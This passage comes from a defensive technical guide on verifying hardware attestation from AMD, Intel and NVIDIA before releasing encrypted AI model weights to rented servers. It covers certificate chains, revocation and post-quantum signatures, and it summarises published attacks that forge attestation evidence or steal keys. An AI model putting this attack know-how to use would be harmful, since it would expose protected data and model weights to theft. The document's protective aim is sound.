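The AMD Root Key (ARK) signs the certificate of the AMD SEV Key (ASK), which signs the certificate of the chip's own key, the VCEK. According to AMD's certificate specification, each product line has its own root and intermediate, except that the Siena processors share Genoa's. Pinning roots can therefore also serve as a coarse policy. For example, researchers have extracted key seeds from Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, and a developer who wants to exclude them can leave Milan's root out of the trust store.

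At the third step, the verifier compares the hardware identifier and patch levels in the VCEK certificate with those in the report. The identifier is 64 bytes long on Milan and Genoa and 8 bytes on the newer Turin. This comparison catches mistakes as well as attacks. For example, if a client leaves out a patch level when it requests the certificate, AMD's service assumes the level is zero instead of returning an error.

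Certificate expiry does not retire an old chip. The root and intermediate certificates last 25 years, and the VCEK certificate lasts seven years from the day it is requested. AMD generates a new VCEK certificate for each request, so anyone can replace an expired one the same day.

A more serious gap is that AMD's revocation lists cannot single out one chip. AMD publishes a list for each product line in the standard format, which identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number, but every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero. AMD can use the list to revoke the ASK, but that would disqualify every processor in the product line. To exclude one chip with a leaked key, the developer needs a separate list of banned hardware identifiers.

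If the provider has loaded the VLEK, the shared key that AMD offers as an alternative, the chain runs from the ARK through the AMD SEV-VLEK Key (ASVK) to the VLEK. The verifier can therefore identify the kind of key from the intermediate certificate.

### NVIDIA's chain: five certificates

Gu and colleagues found that an H100's certificate chain has five certificates, named Root, Model, Provisioner, Device Identity and Attestation. The GPU supplies the last two, and NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine supplies the other three. A compromised driver could supply a false root with a consistent chain below it, so NVIDIA's verifier discards the root it receives and uses a local copy instead.

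NVIDIA's provisioning authority signed the Device Identity Certificate. The verifier checks the chain from that certificate up to the root and queries NVIDIA's revocation service about the certificates. If the chain passes, the verifier requests the GPU's report and checks its signature with the key in the Attestation Certificate. It must then repeat the process for the other seven GPUs.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the verifier reports about these checks. In version 3.0 of the format, the relying party gets the expiry date, the revocation status and reason, whether the revocation response is authentic and fresh, and whether the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report. Version 2.0 combined most of these into a single true-or-false value, which gives a deployer little to base rules on. The claims also include a warning for certificates on hold, which the issuer has suspended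 but can later reinstate. A developer who cannot take back a released key should treat a hold as a revocation until NVIDIA lifts it.

The revocation service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which a client asks about one certificate and receives a signed answer of good, revoked or unknown. In NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the sample answer for a reference-value certificate is valid for 24 hours. The sample command turns off verification of the answer and omits the nonce. This is fine for a demonstration, but a verifier that used the same command could accept a forged "good" answer.

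### When the revocation service does not answer

The developer should release weights only after receiving a valid answer of "good" from the revocation service. Many web browsers proceed when they cannot reach such a service, because otherwise an outage would block ordinary websites. If the verifier did the same, an attacker with a revoked key could defeat revocation by blocking traffic. When the verifier runs inside the rented virtual machine, the provider controls its network connection and can drop its requests to NVIDIA, so the developer should preferably run the verifier somewhere outside the provider's control.

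Caching makes this strict rule more practical. The client described in NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* can keep an answer for a period the user sets, but never past the time the next update is due. Suppose each answer is valid for 24 hours after the verifier fetches it, and the verifier fetches a new one every six hours. The service could then be down for 18 hours before the developer had to stop releasing keys. However, the verifier might not notice a revocation for up to six hours, or for a full day during an outage.

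A verifier on a network without internet access can't reach the service, so someone has to fetch the responses elsewhere and carry them in. NVIDIA's signature prevents that person from altering a response, but they can still withhold a new one and deliver an older one until it expires. Responses fetched in advance also can't contain a nonce that the verifier has just chosen, so the policy has to rely on their dates to judge freshness.

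AMD's chain is easier to check offline. The verifier can store the certificates and the revocation list in advance, but should set a maximum age for the list. Storing the certificates is useful even with a good connection, because AMD may refuse identical requests made within ten seconds of each other.

The developer must still decide what to do with a server that already has the weights when the outage begins. If the operator could already have copied the weights, the developer gains little by refusing to renew the server's access, so an outage alone is a weak reason to shut it down.

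### Who stands between the chip and the developer

A developer who does not want to run these checks can use a service from a cloud provider or chip maker that checks the evidence and returns a signed result. The developer must then also trust the service's operator. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a public review draft from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, distinguishes three types of trust anchor by who is involved in verification.

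| MITRE's type | What the path contains | Whom the developer trusts |
|---|---|---|
| A: silicon-rooted | A certificate chain that ends at the chip maker's public root | The chip maker's certificate authorities |
| B: provider-mediated | A credential or verification service of the cloud provider | The chip maker's authorities, and the provider as the operator of a service |
| C: vendor-service-mediated | A chain or token from a service that the hardware maker runs | The hardware maker, both as manufacturer and as the operator of a service |

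AMD's chain down to the VCEK and Intel's chain from its root authority to the processor's provisioning certification key are both type A. One machine can mix types. If the developer checks AMD's chain directly and uses NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service for the GPUs, the processor is type A and the GPUs are type C. Spina and colleagues require the operator to disclose the type for each element of evidence, so that relying parties can decide what to accept.

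They decline to rank the types because each places a different burden of trust on the relying party, and the right one depends on the relying party and the setting. A hospital that regards its cloud provider as a partner, and mainly fears intruders and other tenants, may lose nothing by using the provider's verification service. The hospital also avoids writing its own verifier, which is easy to get wrong. WhatsApp's client, for example, was missing a firmware comparison.

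This is reasonable for a framework that has to serve many kinds of customer, but the types are no longer equal once a customer has named an adversary. The developer uses attestation to protect the weights from the cloud provider. With type B, a dishonest provider could sign a favourable result for an unprotected machine, so this developer should rule it out. Type C adds no new company to trust, since NVIDIA could already deceive its customers through the design of the GPU. But it adds an online service with its own signing key, and anyone who stole that key could approve any machine.

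Even type A can involve an online service, since AMD generates VCEK certificates on demand. The VLEK is harder to classify because it belongs to a cloud provider rather than to one chip, although its chain ends at AMD's root with no verification service in between. A profile should therefore name the VLEK rather than rely on the letter A or B.

### Genuine devices and authorised devices

A valid NVIDIA chain proves that a GPU with a particular identity came from NVIDIA. This authenticates the GPU as a member of a class that includes every H100 with a valid certificate. NVIDIA doesn't know which eight GPUs the developer has rented and cannot authorise them on the developer's behalf.

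The simplest way to authorise particular devices is to list them. AMD's certificates contain the chip's hardware identifier, and NVIDIA's verifier reports a unique identifier for each GPU. The developer could ask the provider for the nine identifiers when the rental begins and refuse any other device. This keeps out an attacker with a genuine server elsewhere. It gives less protection against the provider, who could list a machine that is in a laboratory.

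A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, proposes that the operator issue a second certificate to each device it receives. Verifiers can then check evidence against the operator's root instead of the vendor's. A tenant who leases the device can also issue a certificate. The device can store several certificates and present whichever one a verifier requests.

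In the usual request for such a certificate, the device signs only with the key it wants certified, which does not show which device sent the request. In the draft, the device therefore puts the request inside an Entity Attestation Token with a nonce and signs the token with an attestation key that already has an endorsement. The operator can then check the vendor's chain and other signs that the device is genuine before issuing its own certificate.

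Once the operator has issued its own certificates to enrolled devices, it no longer depends on the vendor's signing keys staying safe. Someone who later stole those keys could create vendor certificates for fake devices, but those devices would have no certificate from the operator. The operator's certificate does not help if an attacker extracts the key from an enrolled device, because it certifies that same key.

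A certificate for a key derived from firmware stops working when the firmware changes, but it works again if somebody restores the old version. According to the draft, an operator who wants to revoke the certificate permanently needs a separate mechanism, such as a revocation list. The draft does not cover such mechanisms, and its sections on provisioning the certificate and on confidential computing are still placeholders. For now, a developer can ask a provider about operator certificates but should not expect them to follow a common standard.

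### How long the signatures will last

The certificates must remain hard to forge for as long as anyone relies on them, and AMD's root certificates are valid for 25 years. AMD's root and intermediate keys use 4,096-bit RSA, and the chip's key uses ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature algorithm, with the curve P-384. The sample response from NVIDIA's revocation service is also signed using ECDSA with P-384. A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out RSA and ECDSA private keys from the public keys.

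Replacements exist. NIST has standardised ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for establishing shared keys, both designed to withstand quantum computers. Spina and colleagues divide the cryptography in an attestation system by who can change it:

- The operator chooses the algorithms for the system's own messages and for delivering keys. The framework requires post-quantum algorithms here.
- Encrypted network connections depend on the software and equipment at both ends. The framework recommends post-quantum key exchange wherever they support it.
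- The chip maker determines the algorithm that signs the hardware's reports, and a customer cannot change it.

In May 2026 the framework described the chip makers' migration as still to come, and listed a guide to the migration's timelines as future work. The developer should therefore assume that reports from today's AMD and NVIDIA servers have classical signatures, unless the vendor documents otherwise for a particular product.

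How much a vendor can change on a chip already in use depends on what it put into fuses and read-only memory. A random seed in fuses is not tied to one algorithm, so new firmware could in principle derive an ML-DSA key from it. If the code in read-only memory supports only ECDSA, the vendor cannot add another algorithm to it. AMD binds the public key of its RSA root to each device, and that binding presumably lasts for the life of the chip.

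AMD could still replace the signatures on its certificates without changing the processors, because its own servers create them. But the report would still have an ECDSA signature, and an attacker needs to forge only the weakest signature in the chain. Replacing the report's signature would also require a new report format, since even the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, about twice the size of AMD's entire report. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the hardware signs both the report and the Attestation Certificate, so two signatures would have to change on the device. The change is easier in new designs such as Caliptra 2.0, which provides for an ML-DSA identity key alongside the ECDSA one.

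For the developer, the quantum threat to signatures is less urgent than the threat to encryption. Someone who learns to forge ECDSA signatures in 2035 can't change a decision the developer made in 2026, and the developer can stop accepting such signatures once the danger is clear. But an attacker can already record the encrypted message that delivers the weights' key, store it with a copy of the 140 GB of encrypted weights, and decrypt both when a quantum computer becomes available.

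The developer can prevent this now, without waiting for AMD or NVIDIA, by using ML-KEM to deliver the key. A common version of ML-KEM has a 1,184-byte public key, but its size isn't a problem because AMD's report carries only a hash of the key. The weights are safe if the developer encrypted them with AES-256, which Spina and colleagues regard as resistant to quantum computers.

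## Responding when a genuine attestation key has leaked

A manufacturer's certificate shows that a key belonged to a genuine chip when the manufacturer issued the certificate. If somebody later copies the key, the certificate remains valid, and a verifier checking the certificate chain cannot distinguish signatures made with the copy from the chip's own.

Suppose an attacker has copied the attestation key of one genuine server and asks the developer's key-release service for the key that decrypts the model weights. The service sends a nonce, and the attacker puts it in a forged report. The attacker adds the expected launch measurement, which is available because reference values are not secret, along with current firmware versions, a disabled debug setting and the hash of a public key whose private half is on the attacker's laptop. The attacker then signs the report with the copied key. Every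 check passes, and the service encrypts the 32-byte weights key to the attacker's public key, so the attacker can decrypt it on the laptop.

### Three findings, September 2025 to May 2026

Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed the WireTap attack in September 2025. It affects Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older technology that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. The second-hand equipment for the attack cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. A month later, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) extended the work to servers with current DDR5 memory, including those that run confidential virtual machines. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) recovered the root secret of an AMD processor using only software.

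| | WireTap | TEE.fail | EPYC Milan root seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware affected | Third-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4 memory | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | AMD EPYC 7003 (Milan), the first processors with SEV-SNP |
| Access needed | Physical access to the server | Physical access and control of the operating system kernel | Administrator's control of the host, including its stored firmware |
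| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 | None |
| What the researchers obtained | The key that signs SGX evidence | On Intel, the provisioning certification key; on AMD, signing keys of software inside a confidential virtual machine | The seed of the chip's attestation keys |
| What it allowed | Forged SGX evidence | Forged SGX and TDX evidence (Intel); theft of a workload's secrets (AMD) | Forged SEV-SNP reports for any firmware version |

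Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, which made physical attacks easy to dismiss. The attacks are also quick. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives times of under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail. A news report quoted by Schneier in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* gives three minutes for TEE.fail. Any of these times would fit within an ordinary maintenance visit.

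WireTap also describes an attack on the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data encrypted. The attackers joined with forged evidence, and the network sent them the secret from which it derives its keys. The developer's key-release service would likewise send the key to the weights to an attacker who presented forged evidence.

In TEE.fail, the Intel machines had the status UpToDate, which Intel's attestation system gives to fully patched platforms. Even if the developer had required this status, the best Intel offers, they could still have accepted the forgeries.

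A leaked processor key also undermines GPU attestation, although Chuang and colleagues took no key from NVIDIA. They presented genuine GPU evidence from a different computer as if it came from their own, alongside a forged Intel quote. NVIDIA's check passed while the workloads, including a front end for a language model, ran without protection. If the developer had rented an Intel server, one leaked processor key would have made the evidence from all eight GPUs useless, because there would be no trustworthy proof that those GPUs were in the attested machine.

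In the AMD result, by contrast, the researchers did not extract the chip's attestation key, but a signing key from ordinary cryptographic software inside a confidential virtual machine. A machine attacked this way can send accurate evidence and still lose its secrets. The private key that the developer's virtual machine generates to receive the weights' key is a secret of the same kind, so an attacker who controls a genuine AMD server could pass attestation with accurate evidence and then extract that private key.

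### Why a lost root seed defeats minimum versions

An attacker who steals key material from one AMD firmware version cannot use it to derive the keys for later versions, so a verifier can reject attestations forged with the stolen material by raising its minimum version above the compromised one. This does not work if the attacker has the root seed, which can be used to derive the keys for every version.

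Both cases occur in the Milan research. Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the chip's security processor, which they could do only under very old firmware. AMD had raised the version number when it fixed that flaw in 2021, so at this stage they had keys only for a version that any sensible policy rejects, as the design intended. They then used this access to recover the seed on EPYC 7413 processors, which let them forge reports even for firmware that AMD has not released.

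AMD's certificate service will supply a matching certificate for a report that claims a future patch level, because it issues those certificates in advance. A verifier should set a maximum version as well as a minimum, and treat anything above AMD's latest release as a forgery. This check is easy to add, but it only catches attackers careless enough to claim an unreleased version.

The finding limits how far the developer can rely on AMD's security bulletins, which identify fixes by values in the attestation report. For Milan, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the fixed SNP firmware version as 0x1D (29) or higher. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* identifies another fix by a flag, bit 5 of the platform information. The Milan package with that fix left the bootloader's version number unchanged, so a verifier that compares only version numbers could miss it. These checks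 are useful only if the chip's seed is safe, because an attacker with a Milan chip's leaked seed can write 29 in the version field, set bit 5, and sign the report.

AMD also cannot remove the attack's starting point, because the code in the chip's read-only memory cannot change and Milan has nothing to stop a host from going back to the old bootloader. An administrator could have taken the seed at any time in the processor's life, and the attestation evidence would look the same afterwards.

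The VLEK, the shared key that AMD offers cloud providers, does not solve this problem on Milan. Shen and Qin point out that it reaches the processor over a channel protected by the chip's own key. Anyone with the chip's seed could presumably recover the VLEK and sign as any of that provider's Milan servers on the same firmware version. An outsider with their own Milan server still could not do this, because AMD supplies VLEKs only to the provider.

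### Testing the vendors' replies

Intel (2025) responded to WireTap by pointing to its 2021 paper. According to Intel, its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed memory. Intel did not plan to assign the problem a CVE, a public vulnerability identifier. Its *TEE.fail* (2025) left that position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also places physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP and announces no mitigations.

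A fix would need new chips, since Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption. Intel deliberately gave up stronger encryption to protect more memory. Its earlier SGX design for personal computers had stronger encryption but supported only 512 MB of protected memory, while the server design supports up to 1 TB. The developer's weights are more than 250 times the older design's limit. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for organisations to vouch for their own machines, concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not currently realistic.

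Whether it is reasonable to exclude physical attacks depends on who owns the machine. Customers who trust their cloud provider lose little from the exclusion, since other tenants and network intruders have no physical access to the server. Someone carrying equipment into a large data centre would have to get past guards, biometric locks and cameras, probably in front of colleagues.

The argument fails when anyone who presents valid evidence can join a service with a machine at home, because the adversary is then the machine's owner and controls physical access to it. Several blockchain networks worked this way, and Chuang and colleagues criticise the gap between what the vendors promise and what these networks assumed. The networks seem to have accepted the criticism. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response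 either already controlled who could operate a machine or began to do so.

The developer with the rented server is somewhere in between. A large cloud company has a lot to lose by tampering with its customers' machines, so its leadership is unlikely to order it. But one technician with access to the racks could do it, as could someone who modified the memory before delivery, and a government could order the company to do it. The developer can reasonably claim that the hardware keeps out the provider's software and remote administrators, and that the provider's procedures keep out anyone who would physically tamper with the machine. This is weaker than the claim vendors tend to make when selling confidential computing, that "even the provider cannot read the weights".

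AMD cannot use the same defence for the Milan finding, because a hostile administrator with software access is the attacker that SEV-SNP is supposed to stop. In April 2026, AMD told Shen and Qin that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket", since the attack starts from a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. AMD's public bulletin, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), covers only the first step and describes that step as a legacy attack that is not possible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards.

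That is true of a server running the newer firmware, and it should reassure a company protecting its own machines. It is a poor answer for attestation, because the untrusted host chooses which firmware to load. A careful verifier was safe from the old flaw only while the seed stayed secret.

### Genuine keys that sign false evidence

Two findings from September 2026 showed that attackers can produce false evidence without any key leaving its chip. For one of them, *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device from $159 worth of parts that needs brief physical access to the server only once. On Intel TDX, they gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one, and Intel's firmware then issued a valid report containing that measurement. Intel's stronger memory-integrity mode, which the company had recommended against an earlier physical attack,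 does not prevent this forgery. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks had only read data from it.

The other finding, XCA's *Mior* (2026), needs only software. It lets a malicious hypervisor read and modify the memory of SEV-SNP virtual machines or forge valid attestation reports.

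Replacing the key would not help against DDRop or Mior, because the new key could be used to sign false statements too. The developer has to rely on whoever guards the server for protection against DDRop. For a software flaw like Mior, the right response is to require a minimum software version once a fixed one exists, provided the chip's root seed is still secret.

### Choosing a response

The narrowest response is to revoke the leaked key. For an AMD chip, the developer does this by adding the chip's identifier to their own list of banned hardware. Revocation is worth doing as soon as a leak is known, but the developer may never learn of one, because researchers report the keys they extract while thieves have good reason to keep theirs secret.

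Raising the minimum firmware version is still the normal response to a firmware flaw, and it covers a whole class of machines at once. It would not have stopped TEE.fail, which worked on fully patched machines, and it does not help against a lost root seed.

Re-keying gives a machine a new identity so that the stolen one becomes useless. Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement specification, an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular platform. A factory reset of SGX changes the platform's identifier, so the old endorsement no longer matches. A verifier that requires a current endorsement will then reject evidence under the old identity, but one that accepts any valid Intel certificate chain will still accept it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that the tooling had not shipped and that nobody had announced an equivalent for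 SEV-SNP. On AMD's Milan chips, a firmware update changes the attestation key, but anyone who has the chip's seed can compute the new key. Re-keying also makes sense only after the machine is out of the attacker's hands, because otherwise the attacker can repeat the extraction.

If the root secret itself is exposed, the developer should retire that product generation. For Milan, this means leaving its root certificate out of the trust store and giving up the provider's capacity on those processors. The developer could defensibly make an exception for Milan servers it has owned and administered since they were new.

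Shen and Qin report that newer AMD processors check their firmware in a way that blocks the first step of the Milan attack. They do not show that the seed would be safe if an attacker found another way in, and their main hardware recommendation is to prevent later writes to the fuses that store the seed. The developer should ask AMD whether the Genoa and Turin generations have this protection.

Physical attacks instead call for accepting only known machines in known custody. Chuang and colleagues suggest either verifying that a machine is in a secure cloud facility or listing the individual processors that may receive secrets. A list works against leaked keys because a stolen key lets an attacker sign only as the chip it came from.

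Besides identifiers, the list needs a record of each processor's custody, starting when the chip was new or at least from a re-keying that the developer trusts. Otherwise, a previous owner may have extracted the key in a laboratory before the processor arrived in a guarded rack. Somebody also has to vouch for where the machine is. Intel suggests that platform owners identify the platform certificates they hold. Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that a confidential virtual machine runs in its cloud. Google had no such statement for TDX or SEV-SNP when the Ritual engineer compared the clouds, though it was reportedly working on one. Without such a statement, evidence from a Google data centre looks the same as evidence from a basement where somebody runs Google's published firmware.

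For each kind of leak, the choice comes down to roughly this:

| What has leaked or failed | What to do | What not to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Key material for an old firmware version | Raise the minimum version | Waiting for certificates to expire |
| One chip's key, through physical access | Ban that chip, and accept only listed machines in known custody | A fully patched status |
| The root seed, on a generation where software can reach it | Retire the generation | Any version number or flag in the report |
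| No key, but the chip signs false measurements | Require fixed firmware for a software flaw, known custody for a physical one | Re-keying |

The developer should also keep the evidence behind every past key release. After learning of a leak, the developer can use that evidence to identify which releases went to the affected chip or product line, but not which of those releases were fraudulent. The developer therefore has to treat them all as suspect and replace every password, token and private key those machines received.

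### How long a revoked key keeps working

Even after a manufacturer revokes a key, evidence signed with it remains useful for a while. Three settings determine how long:

$$W = C + R + L$$

Here $C$ is the longest time the verifier uses a stored revocation response, $R$ is the interval between attestations, and $L$ is the lifetime of the credentials an attested machine can obtain. The sum assumes that a machine can renew its credentials until its next attestation is due, and that the services accepting those credentials do not check with the verifier again.

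Suppose the verifier fetches revocation answers every six hours, machines attest every four hours, and credentials last one hour. In the worst case, events run like this:

1. At hour 0, the manufacturer revokes the key, moments after the verifier has stored an answer of "good".
2. Just before hour 6, the attacker attests once more and passes.
3. Just before hour 10, when that attestation is about to lapse, the attacker renews a credential.
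4. Just before hour 11, the credential expires.

An attacker can come close to this worst case by attesting every few minutes and renewing credentials at the last moment. The only factor outside the attacker's control is when the revocation falls within the six-hour cycle. If that timing is random, the average exposure is $3 + 4 + 1 = 8$ hours.

| Settings | $C$ | $R$ | $L$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
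| As above | 6 h | 4 h | 1 h | 11 h |
| The same, but the revocation service is unreachable and stored answers stay valid for 24 hours | 24 h | 4 h | 1 h | 29 h |
| Hourly fetching, and credentials that expire with the attestation behind them | 1 h | 4 h | 0 h | 5 h |

In the last row, $L$ drops out because no credential can outlive its attestation. Limiting credentials this way requires no extra traffic, so the developer should do it first. The same settings still allow 28 hours during an outage, so the developer should also shorten the life of stored answers. With AMD, $C$ is the time the verifier takes to reload the developer's own list of banned chips, which should be no more than a few minutes.

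The 11 hours are counted from revocation, which comes after the leak. Shen and Qin reported the seed extraction to AMD on April 8, 2026 and published in May, so AMD knew about it at least 23 days before its customers did. Anyone who had found the same weakness independently had longer to exploit it. Adding 23 days to the 11 hours gives 563 hours, of which the developer's three settings control about 2 percent.

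Shorter intervals still help protect data that keeps arriving at a server, such as users' prompts or the next version of the model, but they do almost nothing for weights that the developer has already released. The key to the weights is a credential that never expires, so $L$ is infinite, and an attacker who has the encrypted files needs to pass attestation only once. Encrypting the next version under a new key limits the loss to the current version. For the current weights, the only useful decisions are which processors to accept and in whose custody, and the developer has to make them before the first release.

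## Obtaining, comparing and retiring reference values

Once the verifier has accepted the signing keys, it can treat the signed hashes and version numbers as genuine. It then compares them with reference values to decide whether the machine should receive the weights. The main difficulty, according to Vahldiek-Oberwagner and Melara in *Proving Attributes about Confidential Compute Services with Validation and Endorsement Services*, is that somebody has to establish separately what each hash guarantees.

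### Who supplies the value for each layer

| Layer | Reference value | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor firmware | A minimum patch level for each component | AMD |
| GPU firmware stored on the card (the VBIOS) | Hashes for one firmware version | NVIDIA |
| GPU firmware that the driver loads | Hashes for one driver version | NVIDIA |
| The driver's own code | Part of the guest image | The developer |
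| Virtual firmware that starts the guest | Part of the launch measurement | The cloud provider, or the developer if the provider accepts custom firmware |
| Kernel, initial file system and command line | Part of the launch measurement | The developer |
| Launch settings | The number of processor cores, and whether debugging is allowed | The developer |

On SEV-SNP, a single hash, the launch measurement, covers several of these rows. The developer calculates its expected value by running AMD's hash chain over the same inputs in the same order. The security processor also hashes the starting state of every core, so the same image has different measurements with 64 and 96 cores.

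Vahldiek-Oberwagner and Melara note that memory size and proprietary virtual firmware can also change the hashes of a confidential virtual machine, which makes the hashes useless to outsiders. Cloud providers have responded by publishing "golden values" for their own firmware. A match confirms that the firmware is what the provider released. This gives little assurance to a developer who treats the provider as an adversary, unless the developer can also inspect the firmware or build it from source.

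### A common format for manifests

The IETF's format for publishing reference values is the concise reference integrity manifest, or CoRIM. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines the format in a draft that had reached its working group's last call by November 2026. A manifest has an identifier, an optional validity period and one or more tags, which contain the values. Each reference value names a component, for example by vendor and model, and gives the measurements to expect from it.

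A signed manifest must carry its creator's signature, and other parties may add theirs. A developer could countersign NVIDIA's manifests after testing a release and have the verifier require both signatures.

Under the draft, a verifier should first record the device's claims as coming from the device. When a reference value matches a claim, the verifier adds a note that the supplier corroborates it. If nothing matches, the claim stays uncorroborated. A missing manifest could therefore be hard to distinguish from a harmless gap, so the developer's policy has to require corroboration for every layer.

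A manifest's validity period is the time during which the signer promises to maintain information about the manifest's status. The software can become unsafe long before that period ends.

### NVIDIA's manifest service

NVIDIA generates a manifest with each build of its driver and VBIOS and publishes it through an online service. The identifier contains the product and version, as in NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, where GH100 is the chip in the H100. For each GPU, the verifier does the following:

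1. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the GPU's report.
2. It fetches the two manifests for those versions, or loads copies that the developer has stored.
3. It checks each manifest's signature and certificate chain, and asks NVIDIA's revocation service about the certificates.
4. It compares the hashes in the report with those in the manifests, position by position. The two manifests divide one numbered list between them, and the verifier reports an error if both have an active value at the same position.

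The verifier chooses the manifest to fit the version that the GPU reports, so an old driver with a known flaw will still match its manifest. NVIDIA can withdraw a version by revoking the manifest's certificate, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users who see a revoked status to switch to another version. Until NVIDIA revokes the certificate, only a minimum version set by the developer keeps the old driver out.

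The GPU manifests use an older XML format called SWID, as the sample in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows. According to a page on the IETF wiki, the service had CoRIM manifests for only one product in April 2025, the ConnectX-7 network adapter. The page criticises those manifests because each reference value names the vendor, "NVIDIA", but no product, so a verifier has to infer the product from the identifier of the surrounding file. A verifier that pooled values from several files could not tell which device each value belonged to.

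Retrieval is not standardised either, so for now the developer needs separate code for each supplier. *Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values* (Howard, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common query format, but it was still a draft in July 2026.

### What the "driver" value covers

A developer on NVIDIA's forum compiled and loaded a modified version of the GPU's kernel driver and found that attestation still passed. The thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explains why. The GPU measures the firmware that runs on its own small processors, including both the firmware stored on the card and the firmware the driver loads at start-up. The driver itself runs on the main processor, where the GPU cannot measure it, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check it directly.

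The "driver" manifest covers firmware that comes with the driver, not the driver itself. This is a serious gap for anyone who relies on the name, because the driver handles the keys that protect traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. The rented server could pass all eight GPU checks while a modified driver leaked those keys.

The developer can close the gap by including the driver in the measured guest image, so that the processor's evidence covers it. How much more of the workload to measure is a separate decision. The developer should ask the supplier of any published value which bytes were hashed and which component computed the hash. The answer may still be incomplete. For example, NVIDIA lists "signed opaque data" among the measured GPU components but describes it only as proprietary data structures.

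### Choosing a comparison rule

| Rule | The value passes if it | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Is identical to the reference value | The hash of the only approved image |
| Set membership | Is identical to one of several listed values | Image hashes during an update |
| Minimum | Is at or above a threshold | Security version numbers |
| Range | Lies between two bounds, inclusive | Patch levels whose latest release is known |

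Hashes can only be checked for equality or set membership, because they have no meaningful order. Version numbers can be ordered, but comparing them as text can give the wrong result. For example, driver 550.127.05 sorts before 550.90.12 because 1 comes before 9, although it is the later release. To avoid such errors, the CoRIM draft specifies that ordinary version names are compared only for equality. It defines a separate security version number for checking minimum versions, which suppliers typically raise only for security-relevant changes and must never lower.

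A verifier needs to check AMD's patch levels against a separate minimum for each component. If the developer requires microcode level 210 and SNP firmware level 29, a server with levels 215 and 28 should fail because its SNP firmware is too old. A verifier that packed the levels into one large number, with the microcode first, would accept the server because its microcode level is above the minimum.

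A range adds an upper bound, such as the one that catches forged reports listing unreleased AMD firmware versions. The developer has to raise the bound before the provider installs the next release, or genuine servers will fail the check.

Birkholz and colleagues also specify that if the evidence and the manifest both give hashes under several algorithms, the hashes must match for every shared algorithm. Otherwise an attacker could exploit the weakest algorithm. If the verifier does not know how to compare a value, it must treat the comparison as failed.

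Strict rules sometimes reject uncompromised machines. H100-generation GPUs can repair faulty memory channels, and a repair changes the GPU's measurements. NVIDIA found that drivers before 550.127.05 did not recognise the change as legitimate, so repaired GPUs failed attestation. A newer driver fixed the problem. An operator could also have restored service by configuring the verifier to ignore the mismatching positions, but the verifier would then have stopped checking whatever else those positions covered.

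### Debug settings and rollback

Starting a virtual machine with debugging allowed lets the host read its protected memory. On SEV-SNP, the launch measurement does not cover this setting, which has its own field in the attestation report. The developer's exact image can therefore produce the expected hash while the provider reads the model weights, so the verifier has to check the debug field separately.

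In a CoRIM manifest, the reference value should explicitly set the debug flag to false, because if it omits the flag, the verifier ignores whatever the device reports about debugging. When the reference value includes the flag, evidence that omits it fails the comparison, because the draft does not treat a missing flag as false. Spina and colleagues ask for a stronger assertion, that debug interfaces have been disabled since the machine started. For the GPUs, NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide lists developer-tools mode as a possible cause of mismatched hashes and tells users to start the device in production mode.

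Rollback means returning a machine to older firmware to exploit a flaw that the supplier has since fixed. A minimum version in the verifier's policy prevents a chip with old firmware from passing, but it doesn't help once the chip's root secret has leaked. Rollback protection on the device goes further by preventing the old firmware from being installed or started. CoRIM has a flag that lets suppliers state which components have this protection.

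A provider that controls the verifier's network connection could also roll back the reference values by blocking the new manifest and supplying an old one, which still has a valid signature. The developer should keep the list of accepted versions where the provider cannot modify it, and use downloaded manifests only to look up the hashes for those versions.

Rollback protection can prevent an operator from undoing a bad update. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that, on systems using its confidential-computing features, NVIDIA does not support downgrading from HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. The developer should therefore ask the provider to try new firmware on one server first.

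### Values for the developer's own image

No outside supplier publishes a hash for the developer's image, so the developer has to create one and needs some assurance that the hash corresponds to the source code its staff reviewed.

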